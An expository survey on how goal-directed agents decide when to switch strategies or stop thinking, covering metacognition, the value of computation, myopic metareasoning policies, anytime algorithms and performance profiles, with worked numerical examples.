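# Where the decision to change strategy comes from in goal-directed agents

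## Goals, strategies and the decision to switch

A goal-directed agent is a person, animal, firm or computer program whose behaviour tends towards some outcome and adjusts to obstacles. Most goals can be reached in more than one way. A mathematician can look for a proof or for a counterexample, and a company can repair an old product or start a new one. Agents often switch strategies before the first has clearly failed. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and artificial intelligence researchers have all studied what determines when they switch, under names including stopping rules, metacognition and plan reconsideration. The question matters for prediction because two agents with the same goal and methods can still behave quite differently if they switch at different times.

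### Two agents with one goal

Suppose a task allows two methods. Method A rests on an idea that is sound with probability 0.9. If the idea is sound, each try at A succeeds with probability 0.2; otherwise, A never succeeds. Each try at method B succeeds with probability 0.1. Every try takes the same effort, and one success ends the task. Two agents want to finish in as few tries as possible, and both start with A, which succeeds on the first try with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

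One of the agents updates its beliefs after each failure. A run of *n* failures has probability 0.8ⁿ if A is sound and probability 1 if it is not. After *n* failures, the weight on "sound" is therefore 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ, while the weight on "unsound" stays at 0.1. Trying A again is better than trying B only while A is more likely sound than not, that is, while 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ is above 0.1.

| Failures so far | 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ | Probability that A is sound | Chance that the next try at A works |
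|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.461 | 0.82 | 0.164 |
| 9 | 0.121 | 0.55 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0.097 | 0.49 | 0.098 |

So this agent leaves A after the tenth failure. It never goes back, because failing with B gives it no information about A. It only needs to look one try ahead, since A's prospects can only get worse while B's stay the same.

The counting agent switches to B after three failures with A. At that point A is still 82% likely to be sound, and another try at A has a 16% chance of working, compared with 10% for B. An agent that gives A up to *k* tries and then stays with B needs 5.5 + 4.5 × 0.8ᵏ + 0.1*k* tries on average. The average is 7.0 for the updating agent, 8.1 for the counting agent and 10 for an agent that uses B from the start. The counting agent does better only when A is unsound, needing 13 tries on average while the updating agent needs 20.

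An observer who knew only the goal could predict that both agents would keep trying until they succeeded, but not that one would switch after three failures and the other after ten. An early switch would not prove that an agent had a different goal or reasoned badly, because an updating agent whose initial confidence in A was between about 61% and 66% would also switch after exactly three failures. In 44% of runs, A works within the first three tries, so the two agents behave identically.

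A *goal* is the outcome by which an agent's efforts count as success or failure. A *strategy* is a way of working towards a goal that the agent can keep to or abandon, such as A or B. The *object level* is the thinking and acting aimed directly at the task, which here means the tries. The *meta level* is whatever monitors the object level and determines what it does next. The *switching mechanism* is the part or process that determines whether the agent keeps, changes or stops its current strategy, such as the comparison of two probabilities in the updating agent and the tally that runs to three in the counting agent.

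### Monitoring and control

Psychologists took the contrast between the two levels from logic, where a metalanguage is a language for talking about another language. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, used it in a theory of how people manage their own memory. Information flows between the levels in two directions. Monitoring informs the meta level about the state of the object level, and control starts an action at the object level, lets it continue or ends it. Nelson and Narens compare the pair to a telephone handset, with control as speaking and monitoring as listening. Control by itself brings back no information, and with monitoring alone the meta level could observe the object level but not change it.

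The relation is also asymmetric, in that the meta level contains a model of the object level but not the reverse. By that standard the counting agent only just qualifies as having a meta level, since its whole model of the object level is the number of failures so far.

Nelson and Narens's main case is a student preparing for an examination. Before starting, the student decides how well each item must be known, with some margin for forgetting. This standard is the "norm of study". After each attempt at an item, the student judges how well it is now known. If the judged level reaches the norm, the student stops studying that item. If not, the student gives it more time and picks a strategy from what they call a library of strategies, which holds an estimated rate of learning for each strategy on each kind of item. The student uses these estimates roughly as the updating agent uses the figures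 for A and B.

This loop can go wrong even when the goal and the rule are sound. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which people were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly. They later recalled 49%. Faulty monitoring is one likely cause, since people can mistake an item that is still fresh in short-term memory for one they have learned. Motivation may also have played a part, and the experiment allowed only one spell of study per item. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* describes a similar error in hurried reasoning, where the ease of reaching an answer creates an illusion that it is correct. An agent with such a misleading signal will stay with a bad strategy or stop too soon, however much it wants the right result.

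Researchers in artificial intelligence use nearly the same model. *Metareasoning* (Cox and Raja, 2008) keeps the object level for reasoning, adds a "ground level" below it for action in the world, and places a meta level above it to monitor and control the reasoning. The most basic decision at the meta level is whether to act now or continue reasoning. A planning program, for instance, always has a best plan so far and must decide whether an improved plan would be worth the delay. For questions about switching, the ground and object levels can usually be treated as one, because an agent can abandon a line of action for the same reasons as a line of thought.

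### The cost of thinking

None of this comes up in classical decision theory, because the theory assumes that thinking takes no time or effort. Leonard Savage, a statistician and one of the theory's founders, illustrated the problem with this assumption in a 1967 example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. A person has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. The digit follows from things the person already knows, and the theory's postulates require people to act on everything that follows from what they know. So the person must compute the digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether the attempt would end in paradox. In his draft he added that he leaned towards paradox but could not demonstrate it.

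The *value of computation* is the gain in the eventual decision minus the cost of the thinking. Suppose the prize for naming the correct digit is $10 and the agent considers all ten digits equally likely. A blind guess is then worth $1 and a computed digit is worth $10, so computing is worthwhile if it costs less than $9. But an agent that satisfies the postulates already assigns each candidate digit a probability of 0 or 1, so it has no uncertainty for the computation to remove.

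The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the problem is "entirely general" and concerns logical consequence as such. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, credits him with the first discussion of one solution, in which the agent treats some inconsistent states of the world as possible and computation consists in ruling them out. The statistician I. J. Good proposed another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes. He replaced the uncertainty about the digit with uncertainty about an accomplice who knows the digit and withholds it. Both devices are artificial, but they make the agent uncertain about what its own thinking would turn up, and it needs that uncertainty to decide whether to think further.

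Good named the wider standard in 1952, long before Savage's example. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) recounts his distinction between type I rationality, which is inference consistent with the axioms of decision theory regardless of the effort it takes, and *type II rationality*, which is behaviour that takes the effort of reasoning into account. The type II standard can reverse the ranking of the two agents above. Updating saves 1.1 tries on average, but the crude rule is better if the calculations take the agent more effort than 1.1 tries. *Why Bounded Rationality?* (Conlisk, 1996) surveys evidence that rules of thumb lead people into systematic errors, but argues that they often give an adequate solution with little effort where a more elaborate method would take too much. Choosing between the calculation and the rule also takes thought,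 and so does choosing how to choose, which is the regress in Lipman's title.

Herbert Simon doubted that agents could usually weigh the cost of further search against its return, because they would have to estimate both in a situation already too complex for them. His alternative was *satisficing*, in which the agent forms an aspiration about how good an option it should find and takes the first option that meets it. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) gives the example of someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers come one at a time, and the seller takes the first that is good enough without working out whether $25,000 might come later. Simon thought that chess players do something similar. A player looks for a move that leads to a clearly won position, explores the opponent's replies, and switches to another move if one of the replies spoils it. Simon tried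 such a procedure on two middle-game positions. There were about 10²⁴ legal continuations sixteen moves ahead, and he had to examine fewer than 100.

Aspirations rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are not. Simon saw that an organism can also respond to failure by keeping its standard and considering more options. He called an organism more *persistent* the more it relies on this second response. The term can mislead, because an agent that is persistent in this sense may go through one strategy after another to meet its standard, while a less persistent agent keeps its current strategy and lowers its standard.

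If an agent knew the value of every outcome and the cost of finding each option, one could work out how persistent it should be. Simon objected that real agents mostly lack this information. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) allowed that satisficing with adjustable aspirations might even be equivalent, in the long run, to optimal choice with search costs included. But he disputed that an agent has to carry out the optimization to behave sensibly.

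### Four origins of a switch

The timing of a switch can come from four sources. The agent may calculate it at the time, a designer or evolution may have fixed it beforehand, or the agent may have learned it in training. The object-level process may also produce it without a separate mechanism for switching.

Horvitz and colleagues describe a program that calculates whether to keep computing or make a recommendation. It advises on treating a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. It must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator, and the right advice depends on the probability that she is in respiratory failure. The longer the program computes, the more precise its estimate of that probability becomes, but if she is in failure, every delay makes treatment less useful. The program therefore compares an immediate recommendation with further computation,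 using information about how its estimate is likely to change.

The rule of switching after three failures is the simplest case of timing fixed beforehand. A programmer might have written it into a program, or an animal might inherit a tendency to leave a feeding place after a certain time without food. Neither the program nor the animal needs to represent why the threshold is set where it is.

Training can produce the same kind of behaviour without anyone choosing a number. An agent might practise on thousands of tasks like the one with A and B, under a training process that reinforces quick finishes. The best number of failures to allow A is ten, but any number from eight to thirteen adds less than a tenth of a try on average. Training therefore favours exactly ten only weakly, and two agents with identical training goals could easily end up with different habits. *Monitor-Generate-Verify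 (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a real example, though it concerns how long to reason rather than which method to use. De Sabbata and colleagues trained language models with a reward for reasoning that made the correct answer more likely, minus a penalty for its length. The models learned to reason briefly on easy problems and at length on hard ones.

The last and least intuitive origin is competition between tendencies. Suppose an agent has a tendency of strength 9 to use A and a tendency of strength 1 to use B, and always acts on the stronger one. Each failure with A cuts the strength of that tendency by a fifth. After ten failures it is 9 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.97, so the agent switches to B. It switches exactly when the updating agent does, yet no part of it watches the tries and decides. One could reply that the strengths are simply the odds for and against A's soundness, and that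 the calculation still happens, spread through the process. Either way, an observer could not tell from the moment of the switch which kind of agent this was.

Language models that write out their reasoning raise the same problem, since the process that writes the next line of algebra can also write the decision to abandon it. Oh and Gobet describe a common design in which a model starts generating an answer at once and checks it afterwards, without first judging how hard the task is or choosing a strategy. They cite a finding that models which start on a poor approach lose nearly 20% in performance and seldom recover. They suspect that the missing step is part of the cause and propose adding monitoring of the kind Nelson and Narens describe, but they have not tested this.

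Real systems mix these origins. The ventilator program calculates at the bedside, but its designers chose what it compares, and it can learn from experience how its algorithms tend to perform. The updating agent could calculate once, store the result as "ten failures, then change", and follow that rule from then on. Nelson and Narens's student sets a standard before opening the book, judges progress while reading, and uses strategies learned over years of schooling. If the student gives up on a list of irregular verbs too early, raising the standard will help only if it was too low. A student who misjudges what is already in memory will still stop too early.

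## The value of a computation

A student who stops studying too early has undervalued one more attempt. An agent that calculates when to switch strategies needs a number for that value to compare with the time and other resources the attempt would use. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) dates the idea to 1968, when J. E. Matheson proposed valuing a computation by how much it is expected to improve a decision, and I. J. Good independently proposed the same for chess programs. About twenty years later, two lines of work in artificial intelligence turned the idea into formulas that programs could use.

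### Two formulas

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of a game program's search as a decision in the same sense as a move on the board. At any moment such a program has a default action α, the move that looks best so far. Before making that move it could carry out some further computation S. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, gives the definition of the value of a computation (VOC) from Russell and Wefald's 1991 book:

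V(S) = U([S]) − U([α])

Here [X] is the situation that results from doing X, and U is the agent's utility, its measure of how good a situation is. The formula compares the situation after thinking with the situation after acting at once. If thinking does no harm except by taking time, the value splits into a benefit and a cost:

V(S) = U(α_S) − U(α) − TC(|S|)

The action α_S is the one the agent would choose after S, |S| is the time S takes, and TC is the cost of that time. The agent cannot know beforehand what S will reveal, so it uses expected values. It repeatedly carries out the computation with the highest value until every remaining computation has a negative value, and then does α. A computation that cannot change the choice of action takes time and has no benefit.

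Many computations do not lead directly to an action. For these, Russell and Wefald's definition averages over the computations that might follow, weighted by their probability.

Horvitz and colleagues developed nearly the same quantity for medical decisions and called it the *expected value of computation*, or EVC. In the simplest case, it is the expected rise in the utility of the result minus the utility lost to the extra inference. Their general formula also covers cases where this gain and loss cannot be separated, such as the ventilator decision, where waiting reduces the value of treatment.

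To calculate an EVC, the program has to forecast its own progress. In one typical run on an intensive-care model, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on a probability halved about every 36 seconds. The program can use a forecast like this (later called a performance profile, here a simple one) to estimate whether another minute of computation is likely to change its advice. In sample cases, it had enough information to settle the advice well before it would have finished the full calculation.

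### One thing to find out

Suppose option A is worth 10 for certain and option B is worth 0 or 16 with equal chance. A computation reveals which, but running it reduces the agent's payoff by 1. An agent that acts at once takes A, because B is worth only 8 on average. An agent that computes first takes B if it is worth 16 and A otherwise, for an average of 13 before the reduction. The value of the computation is therefore 13 − 10 − 1 = 2, and the agent should compute.

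The result depends on A as much as on B. If A were worth 15, finding out about B would half the time gain 1, for an average of 0.5, which is less than the cost. If A were worth 1, the agent would take B without looking, and looking would again gain an average of only 0.5. Computing is worthwhile when A is worth more than 2 and less than 14. Hay and colleagues prove that, whatever the agent already believes, the values of a known alternative at which it should keep thinking form a single interval. If the interval isn't empty, it contains the expected value of the best other option, which here is 8.

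### Thinking as a decision process

An agent that can run several computations in sequence needs a plan for its thinking. The usual model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which an agent in some state picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. An ordinary MDP describes the outside world, but *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) defines a *metalevel MDP* that describes the agent's reasoning.

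| Component | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| States | The beliefs the agent might hold | B unknown, B known to be 0, B known to be 16, and an end state |
| Actions | The computations, plus ⊥, which ends thinking and starts acting | Reveal B, or ⊥ |
| Transitions | How each computation changes the beliefs | Revealing B leads to "0" or "16" with probability ½ each |
| Rewards | Minus the cost for each computation; for ⊥, the expected value of the action that looks best | −1 for revealing B; for ⊥, 10, 10 or 16, depending on the state |

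A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value in a metalevel MDP is the expected value of the final choice minus the expected cost of the computations before it. Callaway and colleagues therefore define the value of computation (VOC) as the expected improvement from doing a computation and then *continuing optimally*, minus the cost of the whole sequence of computations.

The running example is an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. A state is a set of beliefs about how likely each city is to suffer serious damage. A computation is one run of a slow simulation for one city, and ⊥ means ordering the evacuations that look best. The manager might run three simulations for one city, move to another when the first looks safe, and then act. The policy makes each of these choices by picking the next action, so in this model it is the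 switching mechanism.

### Looking one step ahead

VOC is hard to calculate because it assumes the agent continues optimally, so the agent must work out all its later thinking before it can value the next step. Russell and Wefald simplified this by valuing each computation as if it were the last, which gives a policy called *myopic* or *meta-greedy*. This policy is still optimal in the example above, because there is only one computation to do.

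Now let A be worth 12 and let B be the sum of two hidden parts, each worth 0 or 8 with equal chance. Revealing one part reduces the agent's payoff by 0.5. B is worth 8 on average, so an agent that acts at once takes A. If it reveals one part and finds 0, B's average falls to 4 and it still takes A. If it finds 8, B's average rises to 12, which only ties with A. Either way, its best option is worth 12 on average before the 0.5 is subtracted, so the computation has a one-step value of −0.5 and the myopic agent takes A without revealing either part.

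A better policy is to reveal one part and continue only if it is 8. Half the time the part is 0, and the agent takes A for a net 11.5. Otherwise it reveals the other part and learns whether B is worth 16 or 8. It takes B if B is worth 16 and otherwise takes A, which is worth 12. This averages 14, or 13 after subtracting 0.5 for each computation. The overall average is 12.25, so the VOC of the first computation is 0.25.

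The gain depends on being able to stop after a bad first result. An agent that committed in advance to revealing both parts would average 13 − 1 = 12, the same as taking A immediately. An EVC calculated for a fixed amount of thinking therefore does not include the gain either, since it is −0.5 for one part and 0 for two.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic policy would compute, the optimal policy would too, so the myopic policy may stop too early but never too late. They also show that its decision to stop is correct if it would also stop in every state that further computation could reach. The two-part example doesn't meet this condition, because after finding an 8 the myopic agent would look at the other part. Callaway and colleagues point out that the myopic policy is optimal when each computation improves the decision less than the one before. For similar reasons, one step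 of lookahead was enough for the updating agent with methods A and B.

The myopic agent can stop much too early. In one of Callaway and colleagues' tests, an agent predicts whether something will go up or down, gaining 1 for a right answer and losing 1 for a wrong one. Each step of deliberation produces one piece of evidence for one side. If the agent starts with no opinion, the first piece gives it a two-thirds chance of being right. A second piece would either confirm the prediction or produce a tie, so by itself it would not raise the expected reward, and the myopic agent stops after the first piece however small the penalty for another step. Two more pieces would have raised its expected reward from 0.33 to 0.40. At penalties where more than one piece of evidence was worth gathering, a policy with a learned estimate of VOC earned 20% more reward on average than the myopic one.

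Hay and colleagues' remedy is a "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of further computations, but only about one option at a time. It solves the two-part example exactly, because B is the only option left to learn about. In a test with 25 options, it clearly outperformed the alternatives. The myopic policy stopped improving as the penalty for each sample fell, because it soon reached a point where no single sample could change its choice.

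The single-step assumption gives only a rough estimate of which computations matter, but using that estimate can work much better than using none. Russell and Wefald called the assumption "untenable in general", yet in the same paper they used it in a program that played the board game Othello. The program soundly beat a standard search method that used the same evaluation of positions, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

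### Why ordinary bandit methods do not fit

Choosing what to think about resembles a *bandit problem*, in which a gambler divides a series of pulls among slot machines with unknown payouts. Programs for the board game Go had some success with UCT, a method that uses a bandit rule to decide which moves to simulate next.

Hay and colleagues argue that choosing which moves to simulate differs from a bandit problem. Every pull in a bandit problem has a real payoff, so trying a poor machine sacrifices reward. Simulating a move usually takes the same computing time whether the move is good or bad, and only the move finally played affects the outcome. Bandit rules therefore give too few simulations to moves that currently look poor. They also don't include a way to decide when to stop, because they are meant for endless series of pulls.

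For one standard class of bandit problems, the best policy gives each machine a score based only on what the gambler knows about that machine, and always pulls the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show that no such score works in general for choosing computations. In their example, option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Option 3 has a known value, and finding out the value of either of the others reduces the payoff by 0.2. If option 3 is worth 0, the best first step is to look at option 1, which gives an expected payoff of 1.05, against 1.01 for looking at option 2 first. If option 3 is worth 1, looking at option 2 first is better (1.20 against 1.14). The best first step changes even though options 1 and 2 are the same as before, because bad news about option 2 is more useful when there is a good alternative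 to fall back on. An agent can therefore have good reason to switch from thinking about one option to thinking about another because a third has improved.

Optimal thinking can also go on for a long time. The expected number of computations is never more than the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost per computation. In the two-part example this limit is 2, and the best policy uses 1.5 on average. The actual number may have no limit. Suppose A succeeds half the time and B succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. Each simulated success of B cancels out one simulated failure. If each simulation loses little enough utility, the agent should continue as long as the two counts differ by at most one, and there is some chance that they stay that close through any given number of simulations. By then the agent may have lost more utility than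 the decision was worth, but it should still continue because it cannot recover that loss and the evidence is as balanced as when it started. An observer who sees long deliberation over a small matter therefore cannot conclude that the agent has miscalculated.

To test these ideas in Go, Hay and colleagues modified a strong program called Pachi. Their version chose which candidate moves to simulate by estimated value of information, stopped when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a set threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small board, it won up to 64% of games against the version that used UCT throughout. The advantage was greatest when a medium number of simulations was available. With few simulations, stopping early led to bad moves, and with very many, the saved simulations added little.

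### What exact metareasoning costs

Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, studied a harder setting, where the agent alternates between thinking and acting and the world may change while it thinks. Examples are a Mars rover planning as a sandstorm approaches and a drone that must use energy to hover. At each step the agent either follows its current plan or chooses "no operation", which gives its planner time to run. A state of the metalevel problem combines the world's state with the planner's complete internal state.

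Lin proved that solving this problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to the end. This is an encouraging complexity result, but it does not make exact metareasoning useful, because the proof sets up the metalevel problem by running the planner to the end, which is what the agent is meant to avoid. The result also assumes that the agent knows in advance how the planner's internal state will develop. Solving the metalevel problem also takes time, so the agent would have to decide how much time to give it, which starts a regress.

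*Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) reports that most recent studies either use greedy or approximate solutions or consider only small problems. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) wrote in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* that there was still no generally applicable exact algorithm. Even simple planners have a very large number of internal states.

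Lin therefore returned to the one-step assumption. The method uses a planner that keeps an upper bound on the cost of each action and lowers it as planning continues. It assumes the next drop in each bound will be no larger than the last, and uses this to estimate whether more planning could reveal a better action. One version treats the drops for different actions as independent, and another assumes they grow and shrink together. The agent repeats the calculation after each step, so it can keep planning even though each calculation assumes it will stop after one more step.

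To measure how much metareasoning could help, Lin defined the *metareasoning gap* as the expected cost of following the agent's starting policy divided by the expected cost under optimal metareasoning. The optimal cost is too hard to compute, so Lin instead used the cost of the best policy when thinking is free, which gives an upper bound on the gap. Lin ran the tests on a 100-by-100 grid with winds that could help or hinder the agent.

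| Test | Cost of starting policy | Cost of best policy if thinking were free | Upper bound on gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random winds, varying cost of thinking | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Random winds, varying cost of acting | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Thinking and acting very costly at the start | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Wind moves the agent while it thinks | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| The same, with an extra helpful wind | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

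In the random-wind tests, the version with linked drops beat every baseline at every setting, even those using their best parameters. It also did well when the starting cell carried a high penalty, moving quickly to cells with lower penalties before doing much computation. The version with independent drops did worse in both kinds of test, probably because assuming independence exaggerates the value of further computation.

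The method made no large gains in the fourth test, where almost every wind blew the agent away from the goal while it thought. The best approach was to think for one to three steps and then go. Lin's agent did well in many runs, but sometimes the wind carried it into a cell it had never planned for. It had no record of how its bounds had changed in that cell, so it had to think again, and the wind carried it further off. In the last test, an extra wind gave it a way back and it did much better, although the gap at the starting position was smaller. So that gap is only a rough guide to where metareasoning helps.

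Lin tried predicting several rounds of thinking ahead, but the errors accumulated and performance was poor. But looking only one step ahead is also a problem when thinking is riskier in some places than in others. Budd and colleagues describe a robot in a radioactive building that should plan in the safer areas and drive through the dangerous ones without stopping. One-step lookahead cannot take into account that the robot will soon reach a safer place to think, which is one reason they trained a controller instead.

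### Whether a VOC maximizer has a goal of its own

A switching mechanism would have a goal of its own if an objective other than the agent's goal guided its choices. A mechanism that maximizes VOC arguably has no such goal, because every term in its objective comes from the agent's goal. The benefit in the formula is a gain in the agent's utility, and the cost is a loss of that same utility, such as the harm to a patient who waits. If the agent's goal changes, the mechanism's choices change with it. Russell and Wefald made a related point when they contrasted their measure, a real utility, with the "quasi-utility" of earlier ways to score search steps.

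The argument holds only if the loss from delay comes from the agent's goal, and in the ventilator case it does. Suppose treatment has a value of 80 if the patient is in respiratory failure and 60 if not, while no treatment has a value of 0 if the patient is in failure and 100 if not. Treatment is then the better choice if the probability of failure is above one-third. If a delay reduces the value of treating a patient in failure from 80 to 40, the threshold rises to one-half. For a patient whose probability of failure is one-half, the delay lowers the expected value of treatment by 20. This loss follows from what happens to the patient, so no one has to set it separately.

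In Go the link is less direct. A simulation saved on this move can be used on a later one, so running it now gives up whatever it would be worth then. Hay and colleagues doubted that anyone could estimate this value accurately, so they tried a range of fixed thresholds and looked at which ones led to wins. The threshold still depended on winning, but they chose it by trial and error outside the program.

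For language models, designers may choose how heavily to penalize computation. In De Sabbata and colleagues' method, as Oh and Gobet describe it, the value of a chain of reasoning is the increase it produces in the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, minus a constant γ times the number of tokens (the short pieces of text a model produces). If γ were 0.001, a chain of 1,000 tokens would have to multiply that probability by more than 2.7 to be worthwhile. On a question the model already gets right half the time, no chain longer than 693 tokens could be worthwhile, however much a correct answer mattered to the person asking.

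A price chosen this way can make the mechanism's objective differ from the agent's goal. In the example with A worth 10, if thinking costs the user 1 but the designer sets the price at 4, the agent takes A and the user loses an expected 2. The mechanism is then saving computation that the user would be better off using. If the agent's goal is to serve the user, this saving counts as a goal of the mechanism's own, although the designer put it there. If the agent is meant to serve a company that pays for the computing, the saving may be part of the agent's goal.

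Biased estimates can also make an agent misjudge the value of a computation. In a metalevel MDP, the reward for stopping is what the agent believes its chosen action is worth. Callaway and colleagues note that this matches the real reward on average if the agent's model is unbiased. Suppose the agent thinks B has an even chance of being worth 16 when the true chance is one in ten. It calculates a VOC of 2, but the computation actually loses it 0.4 on average. To an observer, the agent might seem to enjoy thinking for its own sake. If someone corrected its belief, a mistaken agent would stop computing, while an agent that valued thinking might continue.

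A worse case is a faulty computation that makes B look worth 16 regardless of its true value. If the meta level can predict this effect on the agent's beliefs, it will value the computation at 16 − 10 − 1 = 5. But the agent will then always take B and average a net 7, when it could have had 10 from A. Maximizing the objective works against the agent's goal here, even though the objective contains only the agent's own utility function. Consistent beliefs rule this out, because an agent that expects to become convinced of something should already believe it. A system with learned or approximate forecasts lacks this guarantee. Unless something checks its beliefs against results, its switching mechanism could favour computations that make the agent's prospects look good over ones that improve them.

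Approximation also changes what the mechanism maximizes. The myopic agent in the two-part example maximizes the value of acting after at most one more computation, so it refuses to look and gets 12 when it could average 12.25. An optimal agent would also refuse if the penalty for revealing a part were more than about 0.67. A single refusal is therefore not enough to tell whether the agent is myopic or places a high value on time. Lowering the penalty would distinguish the two explanations, because the optimal agent would start looking once the penalty was low enough, while the myopic agent would still refuse a first look at any penalty above zero.

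## Anytime algorithms and the decision to stop

An agent with several possible computations must choose among them and decide when to stop. Many programs only have to decide when to stop, because they keep working on a single answer. For instance, a route planner may start with a rough route and shorten it until time runs out. Dean and Boddy (1988) named such programs *anytime algorithms* in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*. An anytime algorithm can pause and resume with almost no overhead, has an answer whenever it stops, and gives answers that improve with time in a well-behaved way.

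Their example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. Someone puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals, behind a partition that blocks the robot's view. The robot has to classify each object after it comes into view and before it reaches the end of the belt, and a longer look makes a correct classification more likely. If the robot's procedure gave no result until it finished, a short deadline would leave it with only a default reaction, whereas an anytime procedure gives it a best guess when time runs out.

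With two objects in view, the robot must also decide which one to think about. Suppose a classification is worth 40 points after one unit of analysis, 64 after two, 78 after three and 86 after four. Object X leaves the belt in two units. Object Y leaves in four and counts three times as much. Only Y can use the last two units. A third unit on Y would add 42 points and a fourth only 24, while a first unit on X would add 40. So the robot should split the first two units between the objects, switching from one analysis to the other even though neither has failed. This earns 274 points in total, compared with 256 if it spends both units on X. Dean and Boddy's scheduling method likewise works backward from the last deadline and gives each slice of time to the object that gains most from it. If every analysis has diminishing returns, shortening the slices can bring the result as close to optimal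 as desired.

### Performance profiles

To schedule its thinking, the robot needs a description of how fast its answers improve, which Dean and Boddy called a *performance profile*. The robot also needs a *time-dependent utility*, U(*q*, *t*), which is the worth of an answer of quality *q* at time *t*. In the simplest case, this is the value of the answer minus a penalty for the time taken. The table gives invented profiles for two algorithms, with a penalty of 10 per unit of time.

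| Time units | Steady algorithm: quality | Net value | Late algorithm: quality | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 8 | −2 |
| 2 | 64 | 44 | 50 | 30 |
| 3 | 78 | 48 | 90 | 60 |
| 4 | 86 | 46 | – | – |
| 5 | 90 | 40 | – | – |

The steady algorithm should stop after three units, with a net value of 48. A monitor that looks one unit ahead stops it then, because the fourth unit would add 8 but bring a deduction of 10. But the same monitor never starts the late algorithm, whose first unit also adds 8 and brings a deduction of 10, so it misses a net value of 60.

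In some real algorithms, as in the two-part example, a first step that is not worth taking on its own leads to later steps that are. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) cites a method for probabilistic inference whose results are expected to improve little at first and substantially later.

The profiles also determine when it is too late to change algorithms. Suppose an agent has started with the steady algorithm and then learns of the late one, which would have to start from nothing. After one unit, switching would yield 90 − 30 = 60 from that point on, while continuing would yield 78 − 20 = 58, so the agent should switch. After two units, switching would still yield 60, but continuing would yield 78 − 10 = 68 because the steady algorithm has less left to do, so the agent should continue.

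A *contract algorithm* is an extreme case of late improvement. It must be given its running time in advance and may have no answer if it stops sooner, whereas an *interruptible* algorithm can stop at any moment. One can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it for 1 unit of time, then 2, then 4, then 8, and so on, and keeping the answer from the last finished run. The worst time to interrupt it is just before a run ends. Just before the 8-unit run ends, for example, almost 15 units have passed and the longest finished run took 4. The ratio of total time to the longest finished run always stays below four, so the lack of a known deadline makes the algorithm at most four times slower.

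### When to check and when to stop

Real algorithms do not improve by the same amount on every problem. Hansen and Zilberstein therefore use a *dynamic* performance profile, Pr(*q*ⱼ | *q*, Δ*t*), which is the probability of reaching quality *q*ⱼ by running for a further time Δ*t* when the present answer has quality *q*. If the agent can see the quality at no cost, the value of its position is

V(*q*, *t*) = max { U(*q*, *t*), Σⱼ Pr(*q*ⱼ | *q*, Δ*t*) V(*q*ⱼ, *t* + Δ*t*) }

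The left-hand option is to stop, and the right-hand option is to run for one more step and decide again. The calculation uses *dynamic programming*: it starts at the last possible moment, when the agent has to stop, and works backwards. For the late algorithm, the value at time 3 is 60. At time 2 the agent can stop with 30 or continue and get 60, and at time 1 it can stop with −2 or continue and get 60. At time 0 it can do nothing and get 0 or start and get 60, so it starts.

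With *m* levels of quality and *n* time steps, the work grows as *m*²*n*, and a computer can do all of it before the algorithm runs. The result is a table that gives "stop" or "continue" for each combination of quality and time, so at run time the switching mechanism only has to look up an entry. The table is optimal if the profile is accurate, checking uses no time or computation, and further progress depends only on the current quality.

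Often checking is not free. Hansen and Zilberstein give each check a cost C and let the agent choose how long to run before the next one. The agent then has two kinds of option for every length of time Δ*t*:

- run for Δ*t* and stop without checking, worth Σⱼ Pr(*q*ⱼ | *q*, Δ*t*) U(*q*ⱼ, *t* + Δ*t*)
- run for Δ*t*, check and decide again, worth Σⱼ Pr(*q*ⱼ | *q*, Δ*t*) V(*q*ⱼ, *t* + Δ*t*) − C

V is now the value of the best option of either kind. For example, suppose a program is trying to repair some software. A working repair is worth 60, each unit of time used subtracts 10 from the total value, and the program can run for at most three units. In each unit, it has an even chance of finding a repair if it has not already found one. It can only tell whether the repair works by running a test.

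| Cost of a test | Best policy | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Test after one unit and, if needed, after two; stop when the repair works | 35 |
| 4 | The same | 29 |
| 6 | Test after one unit; if there is no repair yet, run two more units without testing | 26.5 |
| 8 | Run two units and stop without testing | 25 |

The policy changes at test costs of 5 and 7.5. When a test costs 8, half the time the program has a working repair after the first unit but continues anyway. The program is doing as well as it can, though this might look like poor judgement to an observer.

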